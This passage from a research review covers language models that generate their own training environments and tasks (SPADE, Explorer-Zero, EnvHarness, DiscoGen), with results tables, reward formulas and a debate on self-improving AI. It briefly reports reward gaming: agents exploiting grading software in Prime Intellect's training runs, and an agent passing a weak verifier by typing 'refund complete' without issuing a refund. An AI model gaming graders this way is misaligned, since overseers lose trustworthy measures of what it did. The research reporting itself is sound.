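This matters most when theorems form dense clusters with few links between them. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 theorems that are all connected to one another, and each theorem also has one link to each of five other clusters. A conjecturer moving at random would leave the cluster about once every 200 moves. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer checks where each neighbour leads and favours those that lead to different places. In this example, it would leave the cluster on about five moves out of six. They prove this advantage only for networks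 with a very regular structure, but think it plausible for other clustered networks.

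## Generated environments and the case for escaping a limited supply

Much of the work that people want from language models lacks the exact rules and reliable verifier that come with a theorem written in Lean. To practise giving a customer a refund, for example, an agent needs a simulated shop with tools, records that the tools can change, a request to fulfil and a check on the result. A model that generates this kind of practice has to write all of these parts and make them consistent with one another.

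A mistake in any part of a generated environment can ruin the task. If the refund tool fails to update the customer's balance and the verifier checks the balance, no agent can succeed. If the verifier checks only for the words "refund complete", an agent can succeed by typing them without issuing a refund.

In return, the model gets a much larger task space. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between giving agents more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks in the same environment, and more environments with different rules. It argues that agents need to train in environments with different rules to cope with unfamiliar software. It also proposes a strict test of novelty, under which two environments count as one if an agent could not tell them apart however it acted, even if their code is very different.

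### SPADE

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had a single language model write complete environments and learn to act in them. Each environment is a Python program that sets up a starting situation, responds to every action and awards points. One simple example is a word game in which the agent has six guesses to find a five-letter word and gets feedback after each guess. A cycle has five steps:

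1. As designer, the model reads a document from a large collection, along with earlier environments that taught the agent something, and writes a new environment.
2. The system runs the program and discards it if it doesn't work.
3. The designer writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer.
4. As agent, the same model plays the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it.
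5. The system trains the agent on its points from the attempts without the hint, and trains the designer on how useful the environment was.

Part of the designer's reward is the agent's average score with the hint minus its average without it. This is an estimate of regret, and the hinted agent does the job of PAIRED's second student. The first two rows below are environments from the experiment, and the others are invented:

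| Environment | Average without hint | Average with hint | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre puzzle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Audio puzzle | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent succeeds with the hint, then it can solve the environment, at least by the environment's own scoring. An impossible environment can still enter training, but the designer gets little reward for it.

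Because regret can also be high when the agent always fails without help, the regret estimate makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins without help, and is highest for win rates between 40% and 60%. As the agent improves, its win rate on old environments rises above that range, and the designer has to write harder ones.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 steps each. In the main experiment, the designer wrote 24 games at a time and replaced them every four steps, for a total of about 100 sets. The table shows averages over eight held-out benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and logic puzzles. RLVE is a collection of 400 human-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty.

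| Model | Before training | Fixed set written by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE scored highest at every model size. Its lead over RLVE was largest for the 30B model, partly because RLVE lowered that model's scores on four of the eight benchmarks. Most of SPADE's gain was on puzzles that resemble the generated games. The 30B model improved by an average of 13.2 points on the four puzzle benchmarks and 2.9 points on the other four.

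In a second experiment, the designer wrote simulated tools and databases, with three to five requests for the agent to carry out. The 30B model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9. Its scores on two similar tests rose by three to six points.

Liu and colleagues then changed parts of the system, using the 30B model and the games:

| Version | Average on the eight benchmarks |
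|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| No training at all | 50.2 |
| Designer neither trained nor given a memory | 40.5 |

Each version's score comes from its best checkpoint, selected using these same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Even so, the last row shows that training on badly chosen environments left the model almost ten points worse than no training.

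The weaker versions peaked early then faded, while full SPADE held its gains late in the run. By then the agent was winning between 20% and 80% of the time in about a third of the environments, a larger share than at the start. The designer's environments had also become subtler, with the share of physics games that printed the governing formula in the opening text falling from 25% to 5%.

### Explorer-Zero

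SPADE's designer invents the rules, so it can also get them wrong. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used environments built by people and had a model invent only the goals and the checks. The environments were ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a text environment for school science; and AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications.

The method closely follows Alice and Bob. The proposer explores an environment, announces a task and then carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. The system saves the final state. The solver starts where the proposer started, with only a written description of the task, and succeeds if it reaches a matching state. In one early task, the proposer put a spoon in a drawer, and in a later one it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back.

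The proposer can also mark subtasks along the way, such as having cooled the plate, and the system saves those states too. A solver that fails the whole task still gets a score equal to the fraction of subtasks it completed. This matters for hard tasks because if the solver succeeds 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success, and so provide no training signal under ordinary scoring. Lowering that share to below 5% would take 299 attempts per task. With subtasks, a group of failures can still provide a signal if some attempts completed more subtasks than others.

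If p is the solve rate over eight attempts, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

1 − |2p − 1| + 0.3 × (number of subtasks) + 0.3 × (number of kinds of action)

The first part of the reward peaks at a solve rate of 50%, so tasks get harder as the solver improves. But the other parts can outweigh it. A task with one application and no subtasks that the solver completes half the time earns 1.3. A task with two applications and three subtasks that the solver always completes earns 1.5, although the solver has nothing left to learn from it. The subtask reward could have encouraged proposers to pad tasks with unnecessary steps. In AppWorld, however, proposers that earned it wasted fewer of their steps on actions irrelevant to the final task than proposers that did not.

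Training alternated between proposer and solver for four rounds. The table gives success rates on each benchmark's own test tasks:

| Environment and model | Before training | Explorer-Zero | Human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3 4B | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3 4B | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3 30B | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

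Self-made tasks came close to replacing human-made ones in AppWorld. Starting with self-made tasks helped in all three environments, though those runs also appear to have trained for longer. The AppWorld curve was still rising when training stopped, while the curve without subtasks had been flat since about step 60.

These results don't show how the solver would perform under new rules, because it was trained and tested in the same environment. The approach also shifts human labour without eliminating it. *Explorer-Zero* cites the five months of work that AppWorld's data required from its creators.

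### Reshaping and recombining human-built environments

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from human-built environments but changes how they behave. It places a layer of software between the agent and the environment. The layer can alter the starting situation, restrict what the agent sees or does, or join two tasks together. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the layer can first hide the mug in a closed drawer. The original verifier still checks whether the agent succeeded.

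A language model examines the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness, changes the environment to target it and tests the change on new attempts. People can also specify the weakness. When Huang and colleagues specified that the agent submitted code repairs without running the tests, the model made the environment reject any repair the agent had not tested.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the agent's success rate rose from 47.7% to 54.8% over 300 altered environments and was still rising. The same number of unaltered environments brought it to 52.1%, and newly generated ones to 50.4%. In similar tests the results varied by two or three points between runs, so the altered environments' lead is uncertain. The agent's weights stayed fixed, and it collected written advice from its attempts instead of training in the usual sense.

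In a separate reinforcement learning test, a model trained on altered ALFWorld tasks succeeded at 87.9% of tasks of familiar kinds, compared with 81.4% for a model trained on the original tasks. It did slightly worse on unfamiliar kinds, at 88.8% compared with 89.6%.

*DiscoGen* is a generator of machine-learning research tasks, described by Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*. Each task asks an agent to rewrite some parts of a learning algorithm, such as the formula for its errors. The agent experiments on some datasets, and the generator then tests the new algorithm on others that it had kept hidden. For a research area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the software, the number of tasks is

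2 × 3 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 2 is the number of possible starting points, and the 3 is the number of measures of success. The first bracket is the number of ways to choose which parts to rewrite, and the second is the number of ways to sort the datasets into visible, hidden and unused. Greenhouse-gas prediction has two parts, four datasets and one version, which gives 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks. Adding a fifth dataset would raise the total to 3,240, with the same two parts to improve.

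DiscoGen's 14 areas produce about 99 billion tasks in this way, but 98% of them come from one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning. This is at least partly Compton's oatmeal problem again, in which generated items are all technically unique but seem much the same. However, Goldie and colleagues found that the ranking of the agents they tested changes considerably from task to task.

Their only test of learning was small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the instructions for a research agent 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. Using more tasks produced better instructions, even for research areas left out of the revision process. In those areas, the agent's rating rose from 983 to 1,024, though the margins of error on the two ratings overlap.

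### Large collections and released models

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a collection of more than 365,000 tasks in software engineering, terminal use and web research, gathered from 23 existing sets. Many of the tasks are partly machine-made. The largest set has about 83,500 tasks, made by inserting bugs into working software. Another contains terminal tasks that language models made from questions on a programming forum.

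For several of the software sets, Prime Intellect checked whether each task's tests fail on the unchanged code and pass once the known fix is applied. In one set, 2,232 of 4,703 tasks passed both checks. In another, 6,275 of 32,079 did, but the headline total counts all 32,079.

Even a task that passes can grade agents wrongly. Prime Intellect has seen agents in its own training runs exploit the grading software, which runs on the same machine as the agents. Tests taken from a real repair also sometimes require that repair's exact wording, so they fail agents that fixed the bug in another way.

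There is less evidence about released models. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report*, from November 2025, describes a model with 106 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained by reinforcement learning, using environments from its community hub. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company built 2,500 office tasks with Nvidia to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose score on a test of workplace automation rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. Developers clearly use large sets of checked environments, but these accounts don't establish how much of the work of writing them is now done by models instead of people.

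Only some of this work measures whether ability keeps growing:

| Work | What it generates | Evidence of continued growth |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Rules, goals and scoring | Gains held through about 100 sets of games |
| Explorer-Zero | Goals and checks | AppWorld score still rising after four rounds |
| EnvHarness | Altered versions of existing environments | Score still rising after 300 environments, through written advice |
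| DiscoGen | New combinations of human-built parts | Almost none: a count of tasks and one small test |
| Prime Intellect's collection | Nothing new | None: a count of tasks |

### The case that supply is no longer limited

Three arguments suggest that language models have removed the old limit. The most general is that code can express any task a computer can run. Unlike the generators in POET and XLand, a model that writes Python can add new objects and rules.

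SPADE's results suggest that a model may write only a narrow range of the environments its programming language can express. Without documents to read, the designer had the same language and could in principle have written the same environments. But by a standard measure of variety, 100 of its environments were equivalent to only about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had documents. At one point it wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

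A second argument answers this objection. Most programs are pointless, but a language model can pick out the useful ones because it has absorbed human ideas about what is worth learning. OMNI and *Dreaming in Code* relied on this, and SPADE's gains on outside benchmarks support it. But people also gave SPADE's designer model six categories of skill to aim for, including spatial reasoning and logical deduction. With only two of the six, the average score rose to 53.7 instead of 58.3, less than half of the full gain. The model generated useful programs within the categories it was given, but SPADE did not show that it could come up with those categories itself.

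A model that can judge which tasks are worthwhile may still not know which are possible. Explorer-Zero tested a proposer that wrote tasks from a description of the environment, without acting in it. In ScienceWorld, the solver trained on those tasks scored 4.8%, below the untrained model's 7.0%. The solver scored 24.7% when the proposer could explore first, and 42.9% when subtasks were also added. Part of the difference between 4.8% and 24.7% comes from the verifier, because tasks that nobody has carried out have no saved end state, so the system had to use the solver's most common result instead.

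The most ambitious argument is that better models write better tasks, which then produce better models. SPADE's gain over the untrained model increased with model size, from 5.2 points to 5.7 and 8.1. But the fixed set from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, did worse than the environments that the 30B model wrote for itself. The comparison changed several things at once, since GPT-5.5 wrote everything in advance and had no record of what had worked. Still, it suggests that a weaker model with feedback on how training is going may write more useful tasks than a stronger model without it. In both SPADE and Explorer-Zero, improved models wrote the later tasks, and scores held up or kept rising, but neither experiment isolated how much of this came from better task-writing.

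### The case that it still is

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind set out conditions for unlimited self-improvement in a 2024 position paper, *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He considers a closed system, in which a learner gets no outside information once it has started. The learner can in principle master any skill if its feedback is informative and matches what people want, its experience covers a wide enough range, and it has sufficient scale. Schaul sets scale aside and expects the lasting problems to come from feedback and coverage. The main objections to an unlimited supply also concern these two conditions.

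Critics argue that good verifiers take a lot of work to build, and that those made with less effort are easy to fool. Prime Intellect's rejected tasks support this, even though many came from real software with real tests. SPADE is at greater risk of unreliable scoring because the same model writes both the rules and the scoring. Its system checks that each game runs, but not that the points go to the right behaviour. The improvement on outside benchmarks shows that the scoring was good enough on average over 400 steps, but a longer run would give the agent more time to find flaws in it.

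Explorer-Zero's verifier is more reliable, since comparing two saved states requires no judgement. But the check is correct only if the saved state matches the task description. In one AppWorld task, the proposer recorded the subtask of creating a playlist and adding songs before it had added any, so the system saved an empty playlist as the correct result. EnvHarness doesn't write verifiers, so it can only reshape tasks that already have a human-written one.

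A proposer's knowledge comes from a finite amount of human writing, so critics expect it to run out of new ideas. They also expect a loop that reuses its own output to narrow. The rotating maze is strong evidence of narrowing, but weaker evidence that the model had run out of knowledge. SPADE's documents came largely from the kind of web text and textbooks that language models already train on, so they may have helped mainly by moving the designer away from its usual designs rather than by adding knowledge.

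The experiment did not come close to exhausting the documents. It used 100 sets of 24 games, or 2,400 environments, and the designer had 15,000 documents to draw on. We therefore don't know whether the gains would continue after the documents ran out, or whether rereading a document later, with a stronger model, would yield something new.

A proposer that acts in an environment can also discover facts that were never in its training data. In Explorer-Zero, this didn't stop the tasks from becoming less varied. As training went on in AppWorld, the proposer linked more steps together within each task, but the share of its tasks that used several applications fell from 27% to 18%.

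Neither system is closed in Schaul's sense, because one keeps receiving human documents and the other works in a human-built world. Yang and colleagues sort such systems into five levels by how much people still have to provide during training. They describe the top level, where the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together, as an ideal. Even there, they expect human intentions to enter through objectives, tools and safety limits.

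Computation did not limit these experiments. An AppWorld run of Explorer-Zero took about 29 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and many laboratories could afford a run ten times as long. Model size may be a more lasting constraint. *SPADE* acknowledges that its designer cannot write an environment more complex than the underlying model can express in one go.

### Open-endedness researchers and self-improving AI

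Some of the people behind the earlier systems now want to apply the idea to AI research. Tim Rocktäschel, who worked on prioritised level replay, and Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, are both at Recursive, which aims to build AI that improves itself. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported that the company was valued at $4.65 billion and had not yet published any technical results. According to *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), an interview with one of the founders, Rocktäschel had led the open-endedness and self-improvement teams at Google DeepMind and worked on the world model Genie 3.

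Recursive bases its case on biological and cultural evolution, which, according to its website, "have no ceiling". Clune similarly told Der Spiegel (2026) that open-ended algorithms resemble the way scientists work. These examples show that invention can continue for a very long time, but not that a particular program can sustain it. These processes also had an entire physical world to test their inventions against.

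AI research does offer something similar on a small scale, because an experiment can show whether an idea worked. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. The system achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks, which covered training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. It invented ways of reaching each goal, which is valuable, but people had supplied the goals and the measures of success.

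The Japanese company Sakana AI has gone back to something closer to Tierra. Its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes Digital Red Queen, a 2026 project with MIT in which language models write programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer. Complex strategies emerged without anyone designing them. Sakana AI also reports convergent evolution, in which separate lines of development arrived at similar answers, and this may be a warning for anyone hoping for endless variety.

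Independent assessments are more cautious. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no demonstration yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement, and lists feedback quality among the main constraints.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 leading models on 45 problems in AI research and development, which about 60 researchers had written by hand. They measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7%. A perfect score may be impossible on many of the problems, so that figure probably understates what the models can do. Still, no model averaged more than 6.2% on the problems about pre-training.
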